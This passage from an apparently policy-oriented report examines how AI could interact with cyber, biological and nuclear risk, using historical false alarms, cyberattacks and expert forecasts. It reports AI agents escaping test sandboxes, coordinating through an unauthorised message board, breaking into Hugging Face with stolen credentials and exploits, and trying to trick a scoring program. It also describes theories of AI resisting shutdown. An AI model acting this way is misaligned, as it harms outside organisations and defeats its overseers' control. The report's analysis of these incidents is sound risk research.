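In June 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip caused two more alarms. NORAD constantly sent the other command centres a message that normally reported zero missiles, partly to check that the lines were working. The chip turned some of the zeros into twos, so Strategic Air Command's screens showed 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines on 3 June and again on 6 June, when NORAD was already running its computers to find the fault. The constant messages were meant to make the system more dependable but had created a new way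 for it to fail, much as Perrow's followers would expect. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who investigated, worried that an enemy might deliberately feed stray data into the system to cause the same confusion, an early version of the cyber-nuclear cascade.

The best-known Soviet case happened shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes how a satellite reported a missile launch from a base in Montana, followed by four more, because its sensors had picked up sunlight reflected off clouds. The alerts went automatically to the General Staff, but Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to judge whether they were real. He decided they weren't, partly because his briefings had taught him to expect a massive attack and partly because ground radars showed nothing. The satellite system had entered service the year before,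 although it wasn't fully ready. The timing also made a mistake more dangerous, because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner a few weeks earlier and, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe.

The decision to launch belonged to leaders far above Petrov. If he had reported an attack, they would probably have waited for more confirmation, though nobody can know. Calling him "the man who saved the world", as his admirers do, therefore goes beyond the evidence.

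Petrov's first reason would not have helped in 1979, when the American display showed the kind of massive attack that officers expected. A competent intruder would presumably make a false attack look equally convincing. Independent sensors helped in both countries, which is good evidence for keeping warning channels separate. But none of these alarms involved an intruder or AI, and none came during a direct military confrontation. Sagan argues that if one had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis, American officers might have launched bombers or done something worse.

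### NotPetya

The NotPetya attack, which began in Ukraine on 27 June 2017, is the clearest case of a cyberattack spreading beyond its target. Attackers hid destructive software in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The American and British governments later blamed the Russian military. The software looked like ransomware, which scrambles files and demands payment to restore them, but victims who paid could not get their data back. Within hours it had reached companies far from Ukraine, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck. A White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

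Two of its smaller effects are more relevant to the links between fields. Merck lost some production and had to borrow doses of its human papillomavirus vaccine from a US government stockpile. At the Chernobyl nuclear site, the automatic radiation monitoring system stopped working and staff took readings by hand. There is no public evidence that the attackers chose Merck or Chernobyl as a target.

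Backups that didn't depend on the damaged networks limited the harm. Doses of the vaccine were already in a warehouse, and people could measure radiation at the site with handheld meters. Maersk was lucky that a power cut had disconnected its office in Ghana before the software arrived, which left the company with one intact copy of the data it needed to rebuild its network.

NotPetya supports Acton's warning that malicious software can spread further than its makers intended, though outsiders don't know how far the attackers expected it to go. It is much weaker evidence of biological or nuclear danger. The vaccine shortfall didn't cause an outbreak, and Chernobyl had no working reactor and no connection to nuclear weapons. The $10 billion figure is a rough official total, mostly for lost business.

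### A ransomware attack during the pandemic

On 18 March 2021, while Ireland was dealing with Covid-19, someone at the country's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), opened a malicious email attachment. Criminals spent the next eight weeks moving through the HSE's network, and on 14 May they encrypted its data. The HSE switched off all its computer systems to contain the attack. Hospitals returned to pen and paper, cancelled appointments and lost easy access to scans and test results. Six days later the criminals handed over the decryption key without payment, but the HSE took until September to restore all its servers.

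The attack on the HSE is a real example of how a cyberattack could worsen an epidemic, because it disabled the institution that was treating the sick. The consultancy PwC, which reviewed the attack for the HSE, found that staff had missed several early warnings. The attack could have done more damage. PwC noted that the attackers had not encrypted the cloud system used for Covid-19 vaccinations. The attackers also gave the HSE the decryption key for free, which helped, but a health ministry can't rely on that happening.

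The attack clearly harmed patient care, but whether it affected the epidemic is unknown. Infection rates, vaccination and public restrictions were all changing that spring, so it would be hard to isolate the effect of a few weeks of disrupted testing and treatment.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that spies had used Claude Code, its AI programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. The attackers broke into a small number of the targets before Anthropic closed their accounts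 and warned the victims.

The list included chemical manufacturers, which shows that one hacking tool can reach organisations in several fields. However, Anthropic described a campaign to collect information, with no sign that the attackers tried to cause a physical accident. The AI also sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its work.

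Anthropic is the only source for nearly all of this account. Some outside security researchers complained that the company had not published the technical traces defenders normally use to confirm such a report. Only Anthropic could see the attackers' conversations with its model, but it also had a commercial interest in appearing vigilant.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that researchers in many fields share. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit software flaws to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were supposed to work separately, each in a "sandbox",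 an isolated virtual computer without internet access.

The trouble had started two months earlier, in May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied software. Some of the agents also reached the internet. One OpenAI team saw examples of both late that month. On 27 June a security alert led responders to similar activity, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents then used the service so heavily that it failed on 4 July. Security staff repaired it, but the leaders of the response didn't realise how much the agents had been communicating. Testing resumed on 7 July.

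The agents were online again a day later. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face login credentials already exposed on the internet and shared them with the others. From 11 to 13 July the agents combined such credentials with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software and ran their own commands on dozens of its servers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They downloaded four private collections of code and a limited amount of other data. They also entered customers' accounts or software at two other companies.

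Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI, unaware of its own role, contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. On 19 July the agents' attack on OpenAI's own network set off an alert. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July, shut down the tests and disclosed its involvement on 21 July, thirteen days after the agents got back online.

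Early reports, such as Fortune (2026) in July, suggested that the agents were simply looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. Two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board. The agents found a way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting it.

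They gained nothing from those days of work, because OpenAI's version of the scoring program didn't perform the check they were trying to pass. Impossible tasks probably made matters worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of those discussed on the message board during the intrusion.

The Hugging Face intrusion fits the risk formula poorly because no human attacker intended it. The Federation of American Scientists anticipates this problem for AI systems that escape human control. Weak oversight is normally a vulnerability, but in such a case it would also produce the threat. The intrusion fell far short of a general loss of control, but OpenAI's weak oversight did create a threat to another company.

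The intrusion also provides some of the evidence missing from tests on simulated networks. Agents gained extensive access to the systems of a working company, Hugging Face, though its defenders found them within days. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI says the protections on its released products would have flagged the behaviour. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have publicly tested that claim.

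Biologists also download models from Hugging Face, so tampering with its files could in principle affect their work. The agents altered one private collection of code, but the change never reached the company's working systems. The published reports contain no evidence that the agents sought biological information or approached a military network.

### Other agents that left their tests

Other developers besides OpenAI have had this problem. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. The count doesn't show how many were serious, but it makes the Hugging Face incident hard to dismiss as a freak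 accident at one company.

Agents also reached government services, including the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. That incident is the closest of these to the health sector, but reaching an insurance portal is very different from disabling a hospital or hiding an outbreak. In September, shortly before OpenAI paused training of its latest models, the Associated Press reported that the company's agents had probed US government sites over the summer. Probing a site means looking for a way in, so the report is not evidence that the agents gained control of anything.

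### Gaps in the public record

Nearly all the known AI incidents are computer intrusions. No AI system is publicly known to have reached nuclear command or caused the release of a biological agent. This is partly because an AI agent can't grow a virus by itself and nuclear networks are harder to reach, and partly because cyber incidents are much more likely to become public.

Hugging Face announced its break-in three days after the main activity ended, whereas the Soviet false alarm of 1983 stayed secret until the early 1990s. An American warning system falsely reported a missile launch off the coast of Oregon on 3 October 1979, but records of the incident appeared only with the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Soviet documents are especially scarce, as the National Security Archive (2018) found for the war scare of 1983. Governments also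 sometimes withdraw what they have already released. The US State Department deleted 15 pages about Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise, from its published history, according to the National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83*.

The official explanation for a disease outbreak can also be false for years. After anthrax killed dozens of people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

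Suppose that secrecy leaves each serious AI incident in a nuclear network with only a 10 per cent chance of becoming public within a few years. If there had been five incidents, there would be a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) that the public had heard of none. If there had been 30, the chance would be about 4 per cent. On these invented figures, the absence of known cases is good evidence against dozens of incidents but weak evidence against a handful.

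Even the well-known cases have conflicting accounts. Brown told Carter that officers had rejected the 1979 warning in under six minutes, but according to a later summary by the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". If the summary is right, the outcome depended more on doubts elsewhere in the system than Brown's reassuring memo implied. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown wrote that no nuclear forces did. The sources also disagree on whether an aide woke Carter's national security adviser in the middle of the night because of this alarm or the one in June 1980.

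The company responsible for an AI incident often holds most of the evidence. OpenAI published a detailed account of its failures, including the ignored alert in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew on that account to report that the company had missed several chances to act. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only events from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the first message board, the June alert and the attack on OpenAI's own network on 19 July.

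Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. This is a reason to trust their account of that week, but most of what the public knows about the missed warnings still comes from OpenAI. METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' findings.

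## Expert interviews, surveys and numerical forecasts

Few publicly known incidents have crossed from one field to another, so governments also rely on expert judgment. Experts can describe untested routes to disaster, and some will estimate the probability of each. The results depend heavily on which experts the organisers invite and how they ask the questions, and fairly few people study AI's effect on biological, cyber and nuclear risk.

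### The workshops behind *Converging Risks*

The largest set of opinions comes from workshops that the Federation of American Scientists held with the Future of Life Institute in 2025 and 2026, which more than 300 people attended. The Federation lists six roundtables. Five each covered one subject, such as nuclear command or biosecurity, and the sixth was meant to bring the fields together. Staff summarised the discussions in memos, using phrases such as "several attendees noted", so readers usually can't tell how many people held a view.

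The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports on a discussion among thirty people in February 2025. Participants saw little danger in using AI for maintenance and logistics, and much more in using it for war plans, targeting and advice on launch decisions. They said changes in doctrine or organisation might give a president as much extra time to decide as AI could, with less risk, and they knew of no American process for comparing the options. They also worried that states would assume the worst about each other's automation. A false belief that a rival had connected its missiles to an AI warning system could make a crisis worse.

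More than 50 people attended the biology workshop in June 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes two effects that participants thought needed different policies. General-purpose models may lower the barriers for people with little training, while specialised design tools may extend what experts can do. Participants broadly agreed that testing lagged behind the models. One observed that the research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used AI models made in 2022.

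A month later, 50 people met to discuss cybersecurity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) reports that they broadly agreed attackers' use of AI had been "incremental, not transformative", because criminals were making plenty of money with older methods. Several expected AI to help defenders fix software so quickly that attackers would turn to deceiving people instead. The participants also discussed the theft of model weights, a direct link between the fields. They thought a stolen model could give dangerous abilities to states and groups that couldn't train one themselves, and that security at many AI companies was closer to a university's or start-up's than to the level needed to protect such a model.

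The nuclear discussion resumed in February 2026 with more than 60 people, who mainly concluded that the danger depends on what AI does in the nuclear system. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) also records their complaint that debate becomes unproductive when people treat all risks from weapons of mass destruction as interchangeable. This caution is useful, and it comes from a project whose final report emphasises how risks in different fields interact.

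The roundtable produced less public evidence about the links between the fields. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Global Risk Nexus Project* (2025), a web page that collects the project's publications, lists six workshop memos, but none covers the fields in combination. The workshops are therefore good evidence of what worries specialists within each field, but the claim that a weakness in one field can amplify a danger in another is mostly the Federation's own synthesis.

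### Bad information and the "human in the loop"

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, used interviews instead of group discussion. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) draws on conversations with 32 senior experts in nuclear security and technology. NTI's scientific advisers prompted the study because they were concerned that keeping a "human in the loop" of nuclear decisions might be necessary but insufficient, as new technology can corrupt the information that the human relies on.

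Several interviewees described how an adversary could hack sensors, blind particular satellites, poison data or forge a video of a trusted adviser, so that a president might make "good decisions based on bad information". One interviewee worried about AI-written briefings even without an adversary, because a president who instantly receives a long, polished report could believe that experienced staff had already checked it.

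Interviewees also described attacks on the people who run nuclear forces. Phones and apps generate data that an adversary could buy or steal, then use to identify missile crews and deceive or harass them. Shaw and colleagues give the example of a Ukrainian missile strike that killed 89 Russian soldiers on New Year's Day 2023. The Russian government said the soldiers' phones had revealed their position.

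These accounts add another route from cyber to nuclear danger. Acton's begins with an intruder in a military network, but this one could begin in a commercial database that no defence ministry controls, so stronger protection for nuclear networks would do little to stop it.

The interviews show that the route is plausible but not how likely it is. Shaw and colleagues report a range of views without a consensus, and they rarely say how many people held each one. They first asked which risks from combined technologies made nuclear use more likely, so interviewees were bound to name some. They also asked about opportunities, and the answers included more reliable warning of attack. The interviewees included some members of NTI's board and advisory group, several of whom were interviewed more than once. When interviewees repeated the advisers' original concern, they therefore gave it only partly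 independent support.

The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* welcomes the 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising nuclear weapons. But it warns that AI elsewhere in the command system may give leaders false confidence in what they think they know. Experts at a Geneva roundtable in December 2024 also generally welcomed such promises of human control, according to a summary by GCSP, a Geneva security policy centre. These promises can stop a machine from ordering a launch, but a leader who sees only forged evidence would still have no way to correct it.

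### The Asilomar meeting

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought nuclear and biological specialists together at Asilomar, California, on 8 and 9 April 2026. The participants included staff from AI companies, governments and national laboratories. Herzog and colleagues report that AI will affect nuclear and biological threats differently but that the two share governance problems, because private companies develop models much faster than the responsible institutions can respond.

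This claim is about shared institutions and doesn't imply that an outbreak would make nuclear war more likely. It is a reason for the two communities to work together even if no disaster spreads from one field to the other. Cyberattacks were not one of the meeting's two main subjects, although Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability the day before the meeting opened.

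### Disagreements between the fields

Specialists disagree most clearly about whether speed helps. At the cyber workshop, one participant predicted that AI would let defenders fix weaknesses too quickly for attackers to keep up. At the 2026 nuclear workshop, a panellist argued that delay can calm a crisis by giving diplomats time to talk. Participants warned that faster systems could leave too little time to correct mistakes.

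Biosecurity falls somewhere between cybersecurity and nuclear command in how much it benefits from faster responses. Early detection of an outbreak saves lives, but the biology memo describes how natural microbes often set off false alarms in BioWatch, an American programme for detecting biological attacks in cities, which undermined trust in the system. A general instruction to use AI to respond faster might therefore help a cyber agency but harm a nuclear command.

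The fields also differ over secrecy. Participants in the cyber workshop wanted AI companies to guard model weights much more closely. Shaw and colleagues conclude that secrecy protects nuclear forces less than it used to, because commercial satellites and phone data reveal so much. Both could be right, since a company can protect a file more easily than a government can hide thousands of people. But an official who moved from one field to the other might misjudge how well secrecy works there.

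Nuclear specialists disagree about whether old equipment is an advantage. Participants in the 2025 workshop saw some benefit in the age of American nuclear command systems, because much of the equipment can't yet support AI, which leaves time to write rules. Shaw and colleagues see more danger in failing to change, and want the modernisation programme to emphasise innovation over replacing Cold War designs with newer versions.

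Experts in each field also draw on very different evidence. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cyber specialists can check their judgements against decades of records of software flaws and break-ins. Biosecurity specialists have to reason about hypothetical attacks, because the number of sophisticated modern biological attacks is effectively zero. If a cyber panel and a biosecurity panel each called a risk "moderate", only the cyber panel could compare its answer with many past cases.

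### A survey of 272 AI experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 AI experts in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey anonymously and give reasons, then read one another's reasons and may revise their answers in later rounds. The experts rated 24 risks and estimated the chance that each would cause a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

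The panel estimated that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe if organisations carried on as usual. Among the five most severe risks, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" had the highest estimate, at 21.5 per cent. Weapons and cyberattacks were also among the five, and their estimates stayed above 10 per cent even when the experts assumed that governments and companies took practical precautions.

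The survey can't show how risks in the three fields affect one another, because it puts cyberattacks in the same category as biological and nuclear weapons. The categories also overlap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helped make a biological weapon could belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. The financial threshold also groups very different events together, since a cyberattack ten times as costly as NotPetya could count as a catastrophe without killing anyone.

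The overlap makes it a mistake to treat the figures as separate chances. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one within five years would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85 per cent.

The survey doesn't support that conclusion. One disaster could count under several headings, and an expert who fears rapid AI progress will probably give high answers to many questions. Saeri and colleagues also caution that the figures are averages of personal beliefs, not measured frequencies. The figures are better for ranking broad worries than for predicting how often disasters will happen.

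### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing at least 100,000 in 2028. The experts' median estimate, reported in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, was 0.3 per cent.

The participants also gave conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume a particular event has happened. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problems. A constant yearly risk of 0.3 per cent amounts to about 3 per cent over ten years, and a yearly risk of 1.5 per cent amounts to about 14 per cent.

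A second work, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, covers only attackers acting alone. Its web summary uses past cases, expert opinion and a simple model to estimate what would happen if AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also gave significant help with planning an attack. The full text, *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives higher figures and words the condition about planning slightly differently.

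| Yearly chance of an epidemic | Without the AI advance | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Any human cause, at least 100,000 deaths (median expert) | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Lone attacker (web summary) | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Lone attacker (full text) | 0.15% | 1.0% |

In all three rows, the AI advance multiplies the estimated risk by between five and seven. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both works depend on expert opinion about events with almost no history. The difference between the two versions of the lone-attacker estimate also shows how uncertain such numbers are.

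Experts also estimated the effect of two safeguards. One was to keep the most advanced models' weights private and protect the models against "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). The other was to make DNA order screening compulsory in major economies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the two together brought the risk back close to the baseline in scenarios where AI enabled 10 or 50 per cent of non-experts to make influenza. This result does not apply to the 1.5 per cent figure for the virology test, which is a different condition.

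### A condition that arrived early

Most participants didn't expect AI to beat human experts on the virology test until after 2030. A separate test showed that a model had already done so. The baseline forecast may now need to rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent.

Some arithmetic shows how much the answer depends on this condition. Suppose a forecaster puts the yearly risk at 1.5 per cent with the AI advance and r per cent without it, and gives the advance a chance q of arriving in time. Her overall estimate must then be

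1.5q + r(1 − q).

For this to equal 0.3 per cent, q can't be more than 20 per cent. If r is 0.2 per cent, q is only about 8 per cent. A panel's medians needn't fit together as neatly as one person's answers, but we would expect a low baseline from people who thought the advance was some years away. Someone who stood by her conditional forecast and learned that the condition had been met should raise her forecast to 1.5 per cent.

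There are good reasons not to make that change automatically. When participants imagined an AI that could match virologists, they may have pictured a later system that was also more capable in many other ways. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, AI gave novices no clear advantage in completing the core laboratory tasks, so a high score on the virology test seems to be a weaker sign of practical danger than the forecasters assumed. The 1.5 per cent figure is best read as a warning that experts considered such a score important, and they should now answer the question again in light of the trial's results.

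### The forecasters' record

Experts have repeatedly underestimated how soon AI would do well on difficult tests. Examples include the virology forecast and AISI's prediction that no model released in 2026 would break through its hardest simulated network. The cyber workshop's conclusions were also soon out of date. In July 2025 its participants could fairly say that AI systems had evaded safeguards only in controlled experiments, but within a year OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

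But Hong and colleagues erred in the other direction. The novices in their trial did far worse, with or without AI, than the researchers had assumed when planning it. A planning assumption isn't quite a forecast, and a few cases chosen with hindsight don't prove a rule, but they suggest that a forecaster who has underestimated how quickly test scores would rise shouldn't raise every estimate of harm by the same amount.

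Older forecasts need particular care. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both groups thought biological risk less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. The organisers feared spreading dangerous ideas, so they asked the questions about pathogens in short surveys outside the main tournament, which gave participants less opportunity to debate those answers. The tournament also ended before the release of ChatGPT.

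Researchers cannot score forecasts of disaster soon enough for the scores to be useful. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.3 per cent and another puts it at 1.5 per cent. Each year without an epidemic favours the first forecaster by a factor of only about 1.012 (0.997 ÷ 0.985), so it would take roughly 250 such years to favour her by 20 to 1. A single epidemic would favour the second forecaster by 5 to 1, which is suggestive but far from conclusive. Researchers can score predictions about AI tests much sooner, but skill at those may not carry over to predictions about attacks.

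Some researchers hope language models could stand in for human experts, since a model can answer thousands of questions cheaply. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, discusses early work in which a model's estimates of cyber risk were consistent with one another and moved in plausible directions. Nobody has shown that such estimates match actual outcomes. Groups of human experts also disagree, so it isn't clear which group a model should imitate.

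### Why separate forecasts cannot be multiplied

Each of these figures covers either one kind of disaster or a broad category that mixes several. Multiplying the chances of two disasters gives the chance of both happening in the same year only if the two are independent. For example, if a major cyberattack had a 2 per cent chance of happening in a given year (an invented figure), multiplying this by the 0.3 per cent chance of an epidemic would give 0.006 per cent, or about 1 in 17,000.

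The two forecasts don't justify such a precise answer. The true chance could be anywhere from zero, if the events never coincided, to 0.3 per cent, if every such epidemic came in a year with a major cyberattack. The upper limit is 50 times the product of the two forecasts, and we can't narrow the range using the separate forecasts alone. A shared cause, such as a new AI model, would raise the chance above the product.

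Forecasters can fill this gap by answering one more question:

chance of both = chance of an epidemic × chance of a cyberattack in a year with an epidemic.

If they put the last figure at 10 per cent, the chance of both would be 0.03 per cent, five times the simple product. To help explain the difference, the organisers could also ask for the same forecast assuming that AI abilities stay as they are. If most of the increase disappeared, the forecasters would mainly have a common cause in mind. If it remained, they might be thinking of a cascade, or of a common cause other than AI.

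Multiplying a panel's averages can mislead even if every member believes the two risks are independent. If half the experts give each of two disasters a 10 per cent chance and the other half give each 0.1 per cent, the average for each disaster is 5.05 per cent. Multiplying those averages puts the chance of both happening at about 0.26 per cent. But if each expert's two estimates are multiplied first and the results are then averaged, the answer is about 0.5 per cent, nearly twice as much. The answers differ because the same experts are worried about both disasters.

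Forecasts from different studies may not describe comparable events. The epidemic study used a one-year period and a threshold of 100,000 deaths, while the Delphi study used a five-year period and a threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A joint forecast needs the same period, definition of harm and assumptions about AI for every field.

### How independent the experts are

People who accept an invitation to a workshop on AI and global risk probably take the subject more seriously than those who decline. Just over 60 of the Federation's participants agreed to be named. Most come from American think tanks, universities and government bodies, and seven work at RAND. The group includes some of the best-informed people available, but their shared views are weak evidence of what Chinese or Russian specialists think, or of what American officials know and can't discuss. The 2025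 workshop on nuclear command was unclassified.

The same people also appear in several of these sources. Douglas Shaw led NTI's study and helped write the account of the Asilomar meeting. James Acton and Michael Horowitz are both on the Federation's list. When workshop participants raise entanglement or automation bias, they may be repeating published work, some of it by people at the workshop. Such overlap is normal in a small field, but four reports with the same conclusion may not be four independent pieces of evidence.

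A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If n experts each make errors, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is c, their average is about as reliable as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)c)

fully independent experts. With 272 experts and a correlation of only 0.1, an invented value, the answer is about 10. A large panel reduces the effect of individual mistakes but can't remove a mistake that everyone shares. The Delphi study's range for its 21.5 per cent figure, from 16.9 to 26.4 per cent, should therefore not be taken as a range for the true risk.

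Discussion can add to the correlation. One project member wrote for the Federation of American Scientists that they had started out mainly concerned about nuclear weapons and finished much more interested in how risks connect. This change may be a sensible response to new evidence, or it may partly result from spending 18 months on a project focused on those connections. Organisers could learn more by collecting private estimates before the first meeting and again after the last.

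A related concern is that funding has pushed researchers towards alarm. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is sceptical of fears about AI and nuclear weapons, and notes that millions of dollars in grants have supported research on them. The funders it lists include the US Department of Defense, Anthropic and the Future of Life Institute. These organisations have quite different interests, so the list is weak evidence of such an effect.

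Funders probably influence which questions researchers study. The Future of Life Institute, which paid for the Federation's workshops, also supported the Geneva roundtable on nuclear command. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the Delphi study, and Saeri and colleagues say the bank reviewed the design but didn't influence the results. Two of the Federation's six memos deal with nuclear weapons, but none focuses on how a disease outbreak might affect nuclear decisions.

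## Stating the assumptions behind a forecast

Two officials can read the same test results and disagree about the danger because they assume different things about how AI will develop. A forecast of next year's cyberattacks, for example, depends on assumptions about whether models will keep improving and how quickly criminals and defenders will start using them. If the officials never state these assumptions, they are unlikely to notice when one turns out to be wrong.

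### Three views of AI's future

The Federation of American Scientists sorts opinion about AI's future into three views, which it calls "mirage", "normal technology" and "autonomous power". Many people agree with parts of more than one.

People who see AI as a mirage think companies and investors have oversold a limited technology. In its short guide, the Federation of American Scientists draws on Morgan Ames's idea of a "charismatic technology", one that attracts far greater hopes than its results justify, and cites Alex Hanna's book *The AI Con*. People who hold this view point out that companies can choose flattering demonstrations and that people easily mistake fluent text for understanding. They compare AI with cryptocurrencies and with earlier periods of excitement about AI that ended in disappointment and funding cuts. They worry most about fraud, wasted investment and governments that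 buy systems that don't work.

AI's hacking ability became much harder to dismiss as an illusion after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a working company with its own defenders. But it is still useful to question whether a particular product's abilities are real, as with an AI warning system that has worked only in its maker's demonstrations.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, set out the "normal technology" view in a 2025 essay. They expect AI to matter a great deal, but only gradually, as people adopt it. It is usually compared to steam power and electricity, which transformed industry only as factory owners reorganised work around them. The best evidence for this view is that models are unreliable. A model may solve one hard programming problem and fail at a very similar one, so organisations need people to supervise it and time to learn where it fails.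 If they are right, the main dangers are familiar ones, such as automation bias, fragile systems in important places and less skilled attackers gaining new abilities.

The "autonomous power" view is that within years, AI systems could become actors themselves, with abilities far beyond those of people. The federation cites the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Dan Hendrycks and the Future of Life Institute, among others. They point to AI's fast progress in programming, which could let it speed up the research that produces better AI. They also argue on theoretical grounds that a system with almost any ambitious goal would have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both would help it succeed. They draw comparisons with biological evolution, pandemics and encounters with an unfamiliar intelligence.

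The Hugging Face intrusion gives this view some support, because the agents went well beyond what anyone had asked of them. But they also spent days trying to fool a scoring program for no benefit, which doesn't look much like the strategic behaviour the theory describes.

The federation's guide applies all three views to AI-assisted hacking. The first group would think the danger is overrated, and the second would expect defences to catch up over a couple of decades. The third would fear attacks beyond human control in the near future and want drastic regulation. All three responses are compatible with the same facts about today's models.

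*Converging Risks* relies mainly on the second and third views, because the federation thinks they reveal more about global risk. That choice is reasonable, but it leaves out most of the people who would say the risk is small. The Future of Life Institute, which paid for the work, holds the third view.

Historical comparisons influence all these positions more than their holders tend to admit. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) argues that AI resembles nuclear technology in its worst risks, the Industrial Revolution in its economic effects and earlier computing in how it spreads. He also argues that societies have eventually absorbed every past upheaval, including the Black Death. But the Black Death killed a large share of Europe's people, so a society can absorb a disaster and still suffer terribly from it.

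### Five questions for a proposal

To bring hidden assumptions into the open, the Federation of American Scientists suggests that policymakers put five questions to anyone with a proposal. In plain terms, they are:

1. Who acts: people, people working with AI, or the AI itself?
2. Which evidence and historical comparisons support the proposal?
3. Which risk or benefit is it mainly about?
4. What new evidence would strengthen or weaken the case?
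5. Will that evidence come before it is too late to change course, and can anyone speed it up?

Suppose a government proposes that only organisations it has vetted may use a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, which is strong in both hacking and biology. The rule would last a year, and the developer would have to protect the model's weights against theft. People who hold the normal-technology view and people who hold the autonomous-power view might both support this proposal, but they would answer almost every question about it differently.

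Vetting customers deals directly with the danger if AI is a normal technology, because the actors are then the people who use it. On the autonomous-power view, the model itself can act, so a rule about customers leaves a large gap. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was running the agents in its own tests, so no customer was involved. A rule based on the autonomous-power view would also have to cover the developer's internal use. Neither rule would do much to protect a nuclear warning network from a foreign intelligence service with its own capable model.

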